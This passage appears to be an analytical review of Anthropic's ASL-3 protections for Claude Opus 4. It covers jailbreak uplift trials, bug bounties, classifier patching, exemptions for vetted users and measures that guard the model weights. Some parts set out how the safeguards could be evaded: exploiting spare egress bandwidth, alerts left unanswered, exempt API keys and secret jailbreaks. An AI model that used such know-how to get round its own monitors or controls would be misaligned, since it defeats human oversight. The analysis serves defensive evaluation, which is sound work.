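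The novices worked in three groups of eight. One group had only the internet, and another also had a helpful-only model. The third had a model with safeguards, plus a tool that applied a jailbreak an expert red-teamer had developed. This group did not have to find or understand the jailbreak, so the trial measured how useful the jailbreak was to someone who already had it.

The group with the helpful-only model did significantly better than the other two. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet-only group. It concluded that this jailbreak significantly degrades the model's capabilities, but warned against assuming that every jailbreak does.

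The gap between the helpful-only group and the jailbreak group is the stronger finding. Groups of eight can reveal only large differences, so a significant result suggests that the novices did much worse because they had to use the jailbreak. Luck could still have played a part, since one person scoring 40 points higher by chance would raise a group's average by five points.

The lack of a significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet-only group is much weaker evidence, because a trial with groups of this size can easily miss a large difference. It would miss a difference of 0.8 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much individual scores vary) about two times in three, and statisticians conventionally call a difference of that size large. The difference would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations for the trial to detect it four times in five.

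Suppose, for illustration, that scores within each group had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Even if the two groups had identical averages, the true difference could then plausibly be as large as 16 points in either direction. In Anthropic's later trial with Claude Opus 4, the model without safeguards raised the average score by 38 points. If the benefit were the same here, the jailbreak could restore about two-fifths of it undetected. The result is therefore good evidence that the jailbreak helped less than a model without safeguards would, but not that it gave no help.

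Technical problems further complicate the comparison. The jailbreak group had trouble reaching the model and the tool at first, so Anthropic gave it three days while the others had two. The extra day should have helped, which makes the group's poor result somewhat more convincing. But the problems may have lowered its performance by wasting time and discouraging people. Anthropic checked that participants could get relevant answers through the tool and helped anyone who reported errors. Which effect was larger is hard to tell.

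The choice of jailbreak matters at least as much as the number of participants. An attacker with several jailbreaks would use the one that degrades the answers least, but Anthropic tested only one. Repeating the trial with the best few jailbreaks from the pre-launch bounty, and perhaps 30 people in each group, would have been much more informative. It would also have been slow and expensive, and the bounty ended only four days before launch.

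### The limits Anthropic stated

Anthropic listed three reasons why the results of its large human tests might not carry over to the deployed system. The first is that those tests used earlier classifiers. The pre-launch bounty and the automated comparison partly address this concern, but the detailed human results all come from systems that Anthropic did not ship. Its evidence about the deployed system is either automated or unquantified.

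How hard it is to extract an answer also depends on the question. In the first bounty, only four reports passed the hardest question, while more than 30 passed the easiest. A real attacker needs answers to particular questions, which might be easier or harder to extract than the ones Anthropic chose. This uncertainty is larger because the public challenge covered chemical weapons, while the launch classifiers covered biological ones. Sharma and colleagues recommended choosing test questions that malicious actors would need answered. Anthropic used questions related to its threat model in the pre-launch bounty but did not publish how hard they proved to be.

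Sharma and colleagues also pointed out that their testers used a fixed list of questions on a chatbot, so the tests did not show how well classifiers work in other settings. Customers use Claude Opus 4 to write software and carry out long tasks with other programs, and dangerous information might appear in this work in forms that the tests did not include.

Finally, attackers adapt, and in May 2025 people who break AI models for a hobby or for money had little practice against classifiers of this kind because few models had them. Anthropic expected attackers to develop new methods and its own defences to improve, but did not claim to know which side would gain more. The public challenge gives a small indication of how fast attackers can learn. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, even though Anthropic had deliberately left the classifiers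 unchanged.

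## Finding and patching jailbreaks, and exempting vetted users

During the public challenge, Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged after people broke them. Once Claude Opus 4 was on sale, Anthropic had to find and fix jailbreaks promptly, as the RSP requires. It also had to exempt some scientists from the classifiers without making it easier for attackers to get around them.

### The plan of October 2024

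Anthropic outlined four layers for doing this in its non-binding plan of 15 October 2024. The table compares them with Anthropic's descriptions in its two May 2025 reports.

| Layer | Plan, October 2024 | State, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Adjust the safeguards for partners who pass a check of their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work | In place, with manual vetting |
| Real-time classifiers | Score prompts, and score answers token by token | In place, for biological weapons only |
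| Asynchronous monitoring | A cheap model scans traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one | In place, with no published results |
| Jailbreak detection and rapid response | Retrain the classifiers on new attacks, with stopgaps if no patch is ready | In place, with a retraining method tested on old attacks |

Anthropic therefore had something in place for every layer at launch, but the evidence is stronger for some layers than for others. Outsiders had attacked versions of the classifiers for months, while neither report gives any results for the monitoring. Anthropic wrote only that monitoring "potentially provides a mechanism" for spotting jailbreaks. It also did not mention one planned stopgap, which was to strengthen Claude's instructions while Anthropic prepared a patch.

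### How Anthropic learns of a jailbreak

A successful jailbreak gets past the real-time classifiers, so Anthropic needs another way to detect it. One is offline monitoring, in which a second set of classifiers checks conversations afterwards. These can be larger and slower than the real-time classifiers because nobody is waiting for the result. They can reveal new jailbreaks and show how often attacks succeed, but they run too late to stop the conversations they check.

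Anthropic noted that "retention and privacy constraints" limit offline monitoring, which can only check the conversations Anthropic keeps. It may also miss the disguises that fool the real-time classifiers, if Anthropic trained both on similar rules. It seems to have contributed little. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it had not found the results actionable enough. By May 2026, Anthropic had started a major project to improve data retention for some future models, so a lack of stored conversations may have been part of the problem.

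The standing bug bounty replaced the pre-launch one on 22 May 2025. It initially paid between $1,500 and $26,000, with higher payments for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and gave better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find the best kind of jailbreak would earn $520 an hour, but that assumes the tester succeeds. The serious participants in the public challenge spent about 3,700 hours to produce one clearly universal jailbreak, and at that rate a $26,000 prize comes to about $7 an hour. Smaller prizes for partial successes somewhat improve a tester's odds of earning something.

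The bounty still attracted an average of more than 100 active testers a month, Anthropic reported. Anthropic had raised the top reward to $45,000 by February 2026, though its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) listed $35,000 in March. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that stops them from publishing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This probably puts off people who jailbreak models to build a reputation. Participants also attack a fixed set of biological questions, so Anthropic may not hear of a jailbreak that works better on other questions. Outsiders can separately report universal jailbreaks for biological threats that they find on public forums.

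A bounty can also be slow. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission on all 24 combinations of question and classifier it tried. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. This is good news for later defences, but it means that more than 100 testers a month had missed stronger attacks.

Finally, Anthropic pays threat intelligence vendors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and to look for leaked API keys. Vendors can't see jailbreaks that their owners never post or sell, and may not get into the private groups where people share them. By February 2026 they had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces, but Anthropic admitted that it was hard to tell whether there were none or the vendors had failed to get access.

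If someone finds a jailbreak alone and tells nobody, neither the bounty nor the vendors would identify that person. Of the three methods, only offline monitoring could catch them in the act, so it is unfortunate that Anthropic gave it less priority. Other testers, including government ones, may find the same weakness independently. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two institutes used an automated system to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

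### How rapid response works

Anthropic decides how to respond to a jailbreak based on how widely people know about it, how good the resulting answers are, how much work a fix needs and how much the fix would inconvenience legitimate users. It can often adjust the classifiers in 1 to 10 days. An attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which Anthropic expected to take weeks to months.

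The quicker response uses a technique called jailbreak proliferation. A language model reads one successful attack, summarises how it works and writes many variations that apply the same approach to other harmful requests. Developers then retrain a classifier on these variations together with ordinary harmless queries. The variations help the classifier learn the general pattern, whereas training on the original prompt alone might teach it to recognise little beyond that prompt.

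*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested this approach against six kinds of attack on GPT-4o and two smaller models, each behind a publicly available classifier that checked the user's input. Given one example of each kind of attack, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of unseen, modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless queries barely increased.

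The variations accounted for much of this improvement. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they generated 1,000 variations for each kind of attack. They also had a language model write text-matching rules, which worked well on the original kinds of attack but were much less effective against the modified ones.

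The main weakness of this test is that the researchers chose the modifications in advance. A real attacker whose jailbreak stops working can keep changing it until a version works. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who know about the technique might find ways to exploit it. They also argued that rapid response suits threats in which each failure does little harm, and may be inadequate if a single answer can cause substantial harm. Anthropic's use of rapid response therefore depends on the premise that a novice needs help for weeks or months.

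### The test on 16,000 prompts

Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its prototype. It split the prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on those variations. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting the prompts by date was sensible because it imitates a defender who learns from past attacks and then faces later ones. But both halves came from the same exercise, so many of the later prompts were probably refinements of earlier ones by the same people, and none of those people got to attack the retrained classifier. The result is good evidence that retraining stops attacks similar to those Anthropic has seen, but it is little help in estimating how long a patch lasts once attackers start working around it.

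Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Anthropic warned that deploying it could sometimes take days. Most of the delay therefore comes from noticing the jailbreak, deciding what to do and deploying the fix.

Retraining also made the classifiers block more harmless questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. If five patches each added the same 3.6 points, the classifiers would block about 36% of those questions. That estimate is probably too high, because the test patch covered thousands of attacks at once, and Anthropic thought it could likely reduce the problem by adding harmless examples of advanced biology. But it had not yet shown that this would work, and more false positives would give more biologists a reason to ask for an exemption.

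### One day in five to ten

Anthropic did not explain how it reached its forecast that highly effective public universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, but the conditions for the forecast to hold follow from simple arithmetic.

Let $D$ be the average number of days between a jailbreak becoming public and Anthropic fixing it, and let $T$ be the average number of days between new public jailbreaks. If the jailbreaks don't overlap, the share of days on which one is available is

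$$f = \frac{D}{T}$$

Suppose each jailbreak takes five days to find and patch. Then $f$ stays at or below one day in five only if new jailbreaks appear at most once every $5 / 0.2 = 25$ days, or once every 50 days for a limit of one day in ten. The table shows how this interval changes with the time it takes to find and patch a jailbreak.

| Days from publication to fix | Gap needed for one day in five | Gap needed for one day in ten | Share of days exposed if a new one appears every 50 days |
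|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 10 days | 2% |
| 5 | 25 days | 50 days | 10% |
| 10 | 50 days | 100 days | 20% |
| 30 | 150 days | 300 days | 60% |

Ten days is slow for Anthropic's quicker type of response, and 30 days would be fairly fast for a fundamental redesign. Even a few slow fixes can greatly raise the average fix time. If nine jailbreaks take five days each to fix and the tenth takes 60, the average rises from five days to 10.5, and new jailbreaks must appear about half as often to keep $f$ the same.

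The share of time also doesn't show how long each opening lasts. One day in ten is about 36 days a year, and an attacker who needs sustained help would get much more from 36 days in a row than from 36 separate days. A single slow fix may therefore be worse than many quick ones. If the output classifiers went down and Claude answered harmful questions as a result, Anthropic would treat that as similar to, but worse than, a period with a public jailbreak. It expected this to be rare.

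The estimate excludes jailbreaks while they are secret. If someone uses one privately for 100 days before it appears on a forum, and Anthropic fixes it five days later, the estimate counts five days of availability, although the attacker had 105. Anthropic reasonably treated secret jailbreaks as a separate and less likely threat, but this means the estimate isn't the chance that a determined attacker gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's record would also look better than it should if Anthropic failed to notice a public jailbreak.

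As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak since the launch, about nine months earlier. If such jailbreaks appeared every 90 days on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 5%, so they are probably rarer than that, provided that Anthropic would have noticed them. But the jailbreaks it learned of privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", and it had not finished fixing the most recent one. It gave no repair times. The estimate seems to have held because public jailbreaks were rare rather than because Anthropic fixed jailbreaks quickly.

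### Exemptions for vetted users

The classifiers block some legitimate work in biology and other fields. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for a later model with ASL-3 protections, warns programmers that harmless strings of code can trigger the classifiers. Most customers can rephrase a request or send it to an older model. A virologist may not be able to do either, so Anthropic lets researchers apply for an exemption through its support team.

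Anthropic can exempt an organisation from certain classifier actions if the two have an established relationship and the organisation's legitimate business requires it. Anthropic first checks that the organisation is genuine, has basic security measures and has followed the usage policy. After granting an exemption, Anthropic continues to monitor the organisation's usage and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

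These checks mainly cover the organisation, but an attacker may be one of its employees. Until 19 November 2025, an exemption for a large organisation covered the whole organisation. Since then, Anthropic has limited exemptions to individual employees who can show that they need one. That month it also began to assess whether an organisation's activities or planned use of Claude could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. These improvements came six months after launch.

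By February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, while most other exemptions covered a few hundred people in total. The main exception was a version of Claude for the US government's secret and top secret networks. Anthropic was willing to offer it without classifiers to any number of authorised users, relying on the government's vetting and isolated networks. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers access to Claude Fable 5 for work such as virology, which the model otherwise passed to a weaker model.

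Anthropic's systems identify customers by their API keys, so a thief with an exempt customer's key would bypass the vetting. The classifiers would already be off for that key, so the thief would only have to get past Claude's refusal training.

Anthropic would then depend on its other controls. Its vendors may not find the stolen key, because a thief who plans to use it has no reason to advertise it. Monitoring could reveal a sudden change in usage, but questions about dangerous biology would stand out less on a biology company's account than on that of a company in another field. Once somebody noticed the theft, cancelling the key should be quick.

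The RSP requires Anthropic to show that these controls give the same level of assurance as the safeguards they replace. The May 2025 reports describe the controls but include no test of them, such as an attempt to pass the vetting under a false identity or to use a key that a customer had reported stolen. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes a later programme that vets customers for cybersecurity work and generally requires data retention so that the company can monitor misuse. Neither of the May 2025 reports mentions such a requirement for the 2025 exemptions.

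### Models on other companies' clouds

Customers can also use Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and the ASL-3 criteria apply there too. Anthropic wrote that the real-time classifiers and access controls were consistent across these platforms. Offline monitoring and rapid response also covered all of them, "with some technical implementation differences".

Anthropic later said that it tests its classifiers by regularly sending the same prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, and verifying that all three block the same content. This can catch a classifier that has stopped working on one of those platforms, but not on any other. Anthropic had also committed to taking an inventory of where its models ran and whether the safeguards worked there, yet The Next Web reported that the classifiers stayed off for 133 million contractor chats.

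Offline monitoring is harder on a partner's cloud because Anthropic may not be able to see the conversations. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, model developers have no access to the accounts in which their models run. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that work without human review or stored prompts, although AWS may share the resulting metrics with developers. These metrics can reveal a problem, but Anthropic needs the text of a new jailbreak to generate variations on it. Anthropic could still protect Bedrock customers with a classifier retrained on a jailbreak found elsewhere.

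This arrangement changed a year after Claude Opus 4 came out. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed within AWS. For Fable 5, AWS (2026) told customers that Anthropic required 30 days of data retention and human review. According to a later version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps the conversations for up to 30 days and may review flagged ones without sharing them with Anthropic. Either arrangement allows a slower second review of suspicious conversations, which Bedrock's earlier rules had made difficult.

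## How the model weights were protected

Classifiers, monitoring and patching are no use against someone who runs a stolen copy of Claude, so the other half of ASL-3 protects the model weights. Anthropic published much less evidence for this half. It reported attack success rates and hours of testing for the deployment safeguards, but for security it mainly described its measures, without results showing how well they work.

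### Why thieves would want the weights

Running a stolen model costs much less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent per thousand tokens to use a trained model. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, or basic design, but might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly.

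Weights are easier to guard than the knowledge used to create them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that a brief conversation can give away some training methods. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so nobody can pass them on that way. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the whole file, so a company can restrict copying without stopping their work.

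### Who might try to steal them

The Security Standard mainly covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, hacktivists and corporate spies. It leaves out attacks by states that target Anthropic and, since the change eight days before the launch, by insiders with access to the systems that process weights.

The Activation report also excludes "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors". An APT is a skilled group that breaks into a particular target and stays hidden there, often on behalf of a state. The phrase is probably shorthand for the states and the roughly ten well-resourced groups that version 2.2 of the RSP excludes. Read literally, it could cover more groups, since some criminal gangs also spend months on one victim.

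The attackers who remain in scope are still dangerous. RAND found that many attack methods were more widely accessible than even many security experts realised. Its examples include a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

### Six routes to the weights

Anthropic planned its defences around six routes of attack. Four of them are ways to get in:

- compromising employees' laptops and phones through malware, phishing or theft
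- tampering with the software libraries, development tools or cloud providers that Anthropic depends on
- breaking into an office to steal a device or plant surveillance equipment, or coercing an employee
- attacking servers and cloud services that face the internet, or exploiting mistakes in their configuration

An attacker who gets in this way may have only limited permissions. They then have to spread through the network by gaining wider access (privilege escalation) until they reach the weights. Finally, they have to copy the weights out over the network, through an employee's device or through an outside service.

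Anthropic can stop a theft at any of these stages, so its security doesn't depend on every employee avoiding phishing links. But some attackers can skip a stage. An employee who already has access to the weights, for example, only has to get them out.

RAND listed 38 attack methods in nine categories. It judged eight likely infeasible for criminals, terrorists and insiders but feasible for the strongest state-backed groups, so most of the list is relevant to ASL-3. Anthropic's six routes are broad enough to cover most of the 38 methods.

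They apply less well to methods that copy a model through its answers. In distillation, for example, an attacker collects many answers and trains an imitation on them. Anthropic had promised in version 1.0 of the RSP to limit queries per set of credentials, but the Activation report does not mention such a limit among its security measures. This gap probably matters less for biological weapons than for commercial copying, because the classifiers should keep most of the dangerous answers out of the imitation's training data.

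### Slowing the weights down

The Activation report features four new controls. The most unusual limits egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights. An attacker who has broken through every other defense still has to move a very large file, and a slow connection gives Anthropic time to notice and block the transfer.

The time $t$ in seconds to move $S$ bytes at a rate of $r$ bits per second is

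$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

Anthropic did not publish the size of Claude Opus 4's weights or the limit it set, so suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or $10^{12}$ bytes.

| Outgoing rate | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

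If the weights were copied out at 1 megabit a second instead of 100, Anthropic would have about three months to notice the theft rather than a day.

A limit like this is practical because a language model's normal output is tiny by comparison. An average answer of about 600 tokens is roughly 2.5 kilobytes of plain text, so one terabyte equals about 400 million answers. The same kind of limit would not protect a list of passwords, because the whole list might be smaller than a single photograph.

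But the limit helps only if Anthropic understands its normal traffic. Suppose a group of servers usually sends 100 megabits a second and Anthropic sets the limit at 120 to allow for busy periods. A thief could use the spare 20 megabits a second to steal the weights in less than five days without exceeding the limit. To catch this, Anthropic would have to know where the data is going and why, not just how much there is. The system must also allow some very large transfers, because Anthropic moves complete copies of the weights when it sets up Claude in a new data centre.

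Somebody also has to respond to the alarms. If an alert goes off on Friday evening and nobody looks at it for 60 hours, a thief copying data out at 100 megabits a second can take 2.7 terabytes. An alarm that constantly goes off for harmless reasons is nearly as bad, because staff will learn to ignore it. A thief could also shrink the weights by storing them at lower precision, as developers often do to save memory, with some loss of quality.

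Anthropic expected its preliminary limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet low enough when Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic reported that setting the limits had already helped by forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems. It also saw the limits as preparation for possibly moving the weights to networks with no outside connection.

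### Controlling people, devices and code

Two-party control limits what an attacker can do with one employee's account, so it mainly addresses privilege escalation. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, explain why they need access, and get a second person's approval at that moment. The access then expires automatically. Someone who steals a password would still have to get the key and persuade a colleague to approve the request.

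The weak point in requiring a colleague's approval for access to the weights is that the colleague may approve a request they should refuse. An engineer who approves several routine requests a day may stop reading them carefully, and an attacker who has taken over a real employee's session can give a plausible reason for a request. Two employees could also work together to steal the weights. The servers that run Claude need the weights all day and can't wait for a person to approve each use, so an attacker who takes over one of them may not need approval.

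Anthropic protects employees' devices with binary allowlisting, which blocks every program the company has not approved. This can stop new malware that ordinary antivirus software does not yet recognise as harmful. Anthropic combines allowlisting with software that monitors each device for suspicious behaviour.

Anthropic claimed only that this combination blocks "less sophisticated malware", which seems right. An allowlist does not stop an employee from typing a password into a fake website, and an attacker may be able to misuse an approved program. Allowlists are also especially awkward for an AI company, because its engineers create and test new programs every day. If they need too many exceptions, the list protects much less.

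The remaining featured control, change management, addresses tampering with code in the Anthropic repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, and specific teams are responsible for the most important parts. Developers must also sign every commit, or recorded change, with a cryptographic key, which makes it hard for an outsider to insert code under an employee's name.

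A signature shows which key a change came from, but not whether the change is safe. An attacker who controls a developer's laptop may be able to sign with the developer's key, and then only the reviewers can stop the change. Anthropic uses Claude to help with routine reviews, especially of less sensitive files and small updates to already approved changes. This saves time, but an attacker could get a harmless change approved and then alter it slightly. Anthropic gave no figures for how often Claude catches this. Reviewing Anthropic's own code also does little about flaws in other people's software, so the company relies on scanning and verifying the packages it uses.

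### The rest of the new controls

These four controls are among more than 100 that Anthropic added for ASL-3. Most of the others it described are standard industry practice, such as encryption, separating parts of the network, ending idle sessions, giving each employee only the permissions their job requires, and collecting security logs in one place. It also set up honeypots, which are fake systems or files that no employee has a reason to access, so anyone who does is probably an intruder.

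The figure of 100 controls doesn't mean much without a list, because a control can be as large as two-party approval or as small as a timer that locks a screen. Most of the controls are ordinary, but ordinary controls matter because attackers usually exploit ordinary failures. RAND considered applying the fundamentals everywhere to be the most important measure at lower levels of security.

### From the 2023 proposals to the finished controls

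The earliest dated description of this work is Anthropic's post *Frontier Model Security*, published on 25 July 2023, eight weeks before the first RSP. Anthropic argued that two-party control was necessary to secure advanced AI systems, and compared it to a vault that takes two people with two keys to open. It wanted AI companies to apply this control to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy their most advanced models. Anthropic was already implementing two-party control and two established standards for secure software development, and thought even small AI companies could do the same.

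Anthropic's 2023 proposal was broader than the control it described in 2025, which applies to employees who need access to model weights. Anthropic may have had similar rules for its other systems, and the extra code reviews follow the same principle. But the Activation report does not show that Anthropic carried out everything it had recommended.

The security appendix to version 1.0 of the RSP added several other measures that Anthropic later featured or mentioned, including devices that run only approved software, signatures on software before deployment, and honeypots. By September 2023, Anthropic's plans therefore included versions of three of the four featured controls, all except egress limits.

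RAND published its report in May 2024. In October, Anthropic published a list of 17 controls that it planned to include in ASL-3. The list was useful, but it fell slightly short of the fuller one Anthropic had promised in 2023 because it didn't separate finished controls from planned ones. The table compares the October list with the Activation report.

| Planned in October 2024 | Described in May 2025 |
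|---|---|
| Clearance levels and permissions for each role, also covering training techniques | Permissions for each role; no mention of clearance levels |
| Research tools that give no direct access to weights | No mention |
| A complete inventory of software | No mention |
| Scanning of outside software packages | Scanning and verification of packages |
| Records of where software came from | A build process that verifies signatures |
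| Only approved software on every employee device | Binary allowlisting |
| Automatic security updates for devices | Monitoring of device health; no mention of updates |
| Hardware from vetted manufacturers | Hardware from vetted vendors |
| An Executive Risk Council to oversee security | No mention |
| Temporary access to weights with other people's approval, and mandatory code review | Two-party control, and additional review of some code changes |
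| Security review of infrastructure changes | Security review of infrastructure changes |
| Standards for cloud configuration, with regular audits | Configuration standards; no mention of regular cloud audits |
| Attack tests by outside experts and an in-house team | Simulated attacks, and penetration tests by outside experts |
| Central storage and analysis of security logs | Central logging with automated analysis |
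| Manual and automated monitoring of access to weights | Monitoring of access to weights |
| Honeypots, including fake model weights | Honeypots; no mention of fake weights |
| Sweeps of offices for listening devices and intruders | Office security, monitoring and guest management; no mention of sweeps |
| No egress limits | Preliminary egress limits |

A control that the May report doesn't mention may still have been in place, because Anthropic said that its summary left some measures out. Anthropic also has good reasons to keep certain controls secret, though secrecy would be an odd reason to omit fake weights, which it had announced seven months earlier.

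The May 2025 report's most important omission is probably the research tools that would let employees use a model without being able to copy its weights. Such tools make it harder for a dishonest employee, or a hacker with an employee's account, to steal the weights. RAND called this a critical part of reducing insider risk, and Anthropic had promised something similar in 2023. Readers can't tell from the report whether Anthropic had finished these tools, replaced them with something else or simply not mentioned them.

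Egress limits are the main addition. The October list covered only "key" controls, so Anthropic may already have been working on egress limits, but it had not said so publicly.

### How ASL-3 compares with RAND's levels

RAND's report is the most useful outside standard for judging these measures. It defines five security levels (SLs) by which attackers a system can probably stop, and lists measures for each level. The last column below roughly compares the levels with Anthropic's stated aims, and does not rate the company's security.

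| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Closest Anthropic standard |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Below ASL-2 |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | ASL-2 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies and insiders | ASL-3, except for insiders with access to systems that process weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet specified |
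| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Possibly ASL-4 or higher |

ASL-3 is therefore meant to protect against roughly the same outside attackers as SL3, but against fewer insiders. The difference is significant because reducing insider risk is a key goal of SL3. Like Greenblatt, RAND thought that measures against insiders also help against outsiders who hack an employee. RAND described insiders as one of the biggest remaining risks at SL2, which does not cover them.

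Several of Anthropic's controls match the SL3 list, including approval by more than one person, honeypots and careful purchasing of hardware. SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security, frequent checks that systems have not changed unexpectedly, and access to weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. The Activation report does not give enough detail to check whether Anthropic met these three requirements, so having similar aims does not establish that it had all the same measures.

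Egress limits go beyond SL3, since RAND first lists "hardware-enforced limits on output rate" at SL4, the level meant to stop most operations by leading state-backed groups. Anthropic did not say whether its limits run in hardware. If they run in software, an attacker who takes over that software might be able to raise them. Even so, adopting a preliminary version of an SL4 measure suggests that Anthropic was trying to do more in this area than the standard required.

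RAND's levels are not completely independent of Anthropic, which consulted RAND's authors when it wrote its 2023 commitments. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies, and thanked Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic. Some of the similarity between the lists therefore comes from people contributing to both. RAND also warned that its levels are neither a complete standard nor a way to check compliance.

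RAND's 2026 report, which adapts the security levels to training methods and other research knowledge, describes the measures at the lower levels as close to practices that most leading developers "might already be implementing". That wording is too tentative to be evidence about any one company, and "lower levels" may not include SL3.

### What the staffing and audits show

At launch, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles. Anthropic considered that this fulfilled the RSP's expectation of roughly 5–10%.

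The share of Anthropic's employees working in security was only just above the 5% mark. If the company had grown by 4% without adding anyone to security, the share would have fallen to 5%. The figure also includes "security-adjacent" roles, which Anthropic did not define, and it measures effort rather than results. A small team of excellent engineers may protect the weights better than a large team that mostly does paperwork. The figure is mainly useful as a sign that Anthropic took security seriously enough to pay for the staff.

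Anthropic also listed four certifications and attestations. For SOC 2 Type 2, an outside auditor checks whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of time. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO 42001 covers how it manages AI. CSA STAR Level 2 is an outside assessment of cloud security. These are better evidence than Anthropic's own description because outsiders had to examine its procedures.

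However, none of the four certifications was designed to test whether a criminal gang could steal a frontier model. An auditor can confirm that employees need approval to reach a system without finding out whether the approvers read the requests. The certificates also cover the company's general security, so they don't show that the newest ASL-3 controls worked. RAND lists Google and Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and both had formal procedures.

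Outside audits of the ASL-3 controls themselves would be more informative. Anthropic had commissioned outside audits of its initial design, which produced "important suggestions" for improving it. This is a good sign, since outsiders reviewed the plans early enough for Anthropic to change them. But Anthropic did not name the auditors or publish their findings, and a design review does not test whether the finished controls work.

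The Security Standard requires only plans for such checks, and Anthropic expected the checks to cover a sample of the controls in operation. In the Activation report, Anthropic said that it hires outside testers to simulate attacks on its systems and would continue to do so. It didn't report how many attacks they had tried or whether any had reached the weights. Some details would help real attackers, but a statement that testers had failed to reach the weights after a certain number of weeks probably would not.

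### Copies in other companies' data centres

Amazon and Google host Claude, so their data centres also hold copies of the weights, which could be stolen from either company even if Anthropic's own systems were secure. Anthropic requires partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including multi-party code review, protections against insiders, audit logs and approval for access to model deployments.

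Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably violating its own standard. The standard is meant to protect against corporate espionage teams, and he thought that such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could extract the weights from a server if a senior executive helped it get physical access. Microsoft had just begun to offer Claude, and Habryka suspected that its data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's.

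Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He did not discuss particular partners. He and another Anthropic employee also thought that the insider exclusion put Habryka's scenario outside the standard, but that argument depends on the disputed broad reading of "insider".

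One participant in the discussion said that Amazon designed its servers so that no employee, however senior, can read a customer's data, and that the security consultancy NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that undermined this claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have a long history of breaking into it. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to resist such attacks, and took this as a sign that data centres did not yet meet those requirements.

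Both points may be true. Amazon's design probably stops a curious or corrupt technician, but a well-equipped team with an executive's support and plenty of time would be much harder to stop. The review covered Amazon's system, so it doesn't show that Google's or Microsoft's is equally good. The Anthropic employee guessed that people who could log in to the same machines without authorised access would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, but was "not personally confident of that".

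This scenario is probably not the main concern for biological weapons, because a technology company that stole Claude would presumably want to improve its own models, not give a copy to terrorists. Habryka himself estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he did not consider Anthropic's choice very reckless. But each additional data centre gives criminals another place to attack, and Anthropic has to rely partly on its partners to keep them out.

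The quality of these controls still matters for later models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in 2026 to keep at least ASL-3 protections, including the security controls, for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, regardless of what its competitors do.

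## Why Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold. Under the RSP, failing to show this has the same effect as crossing the threshold, so inconclusive tests favour the stronger protections.

### The activation rule

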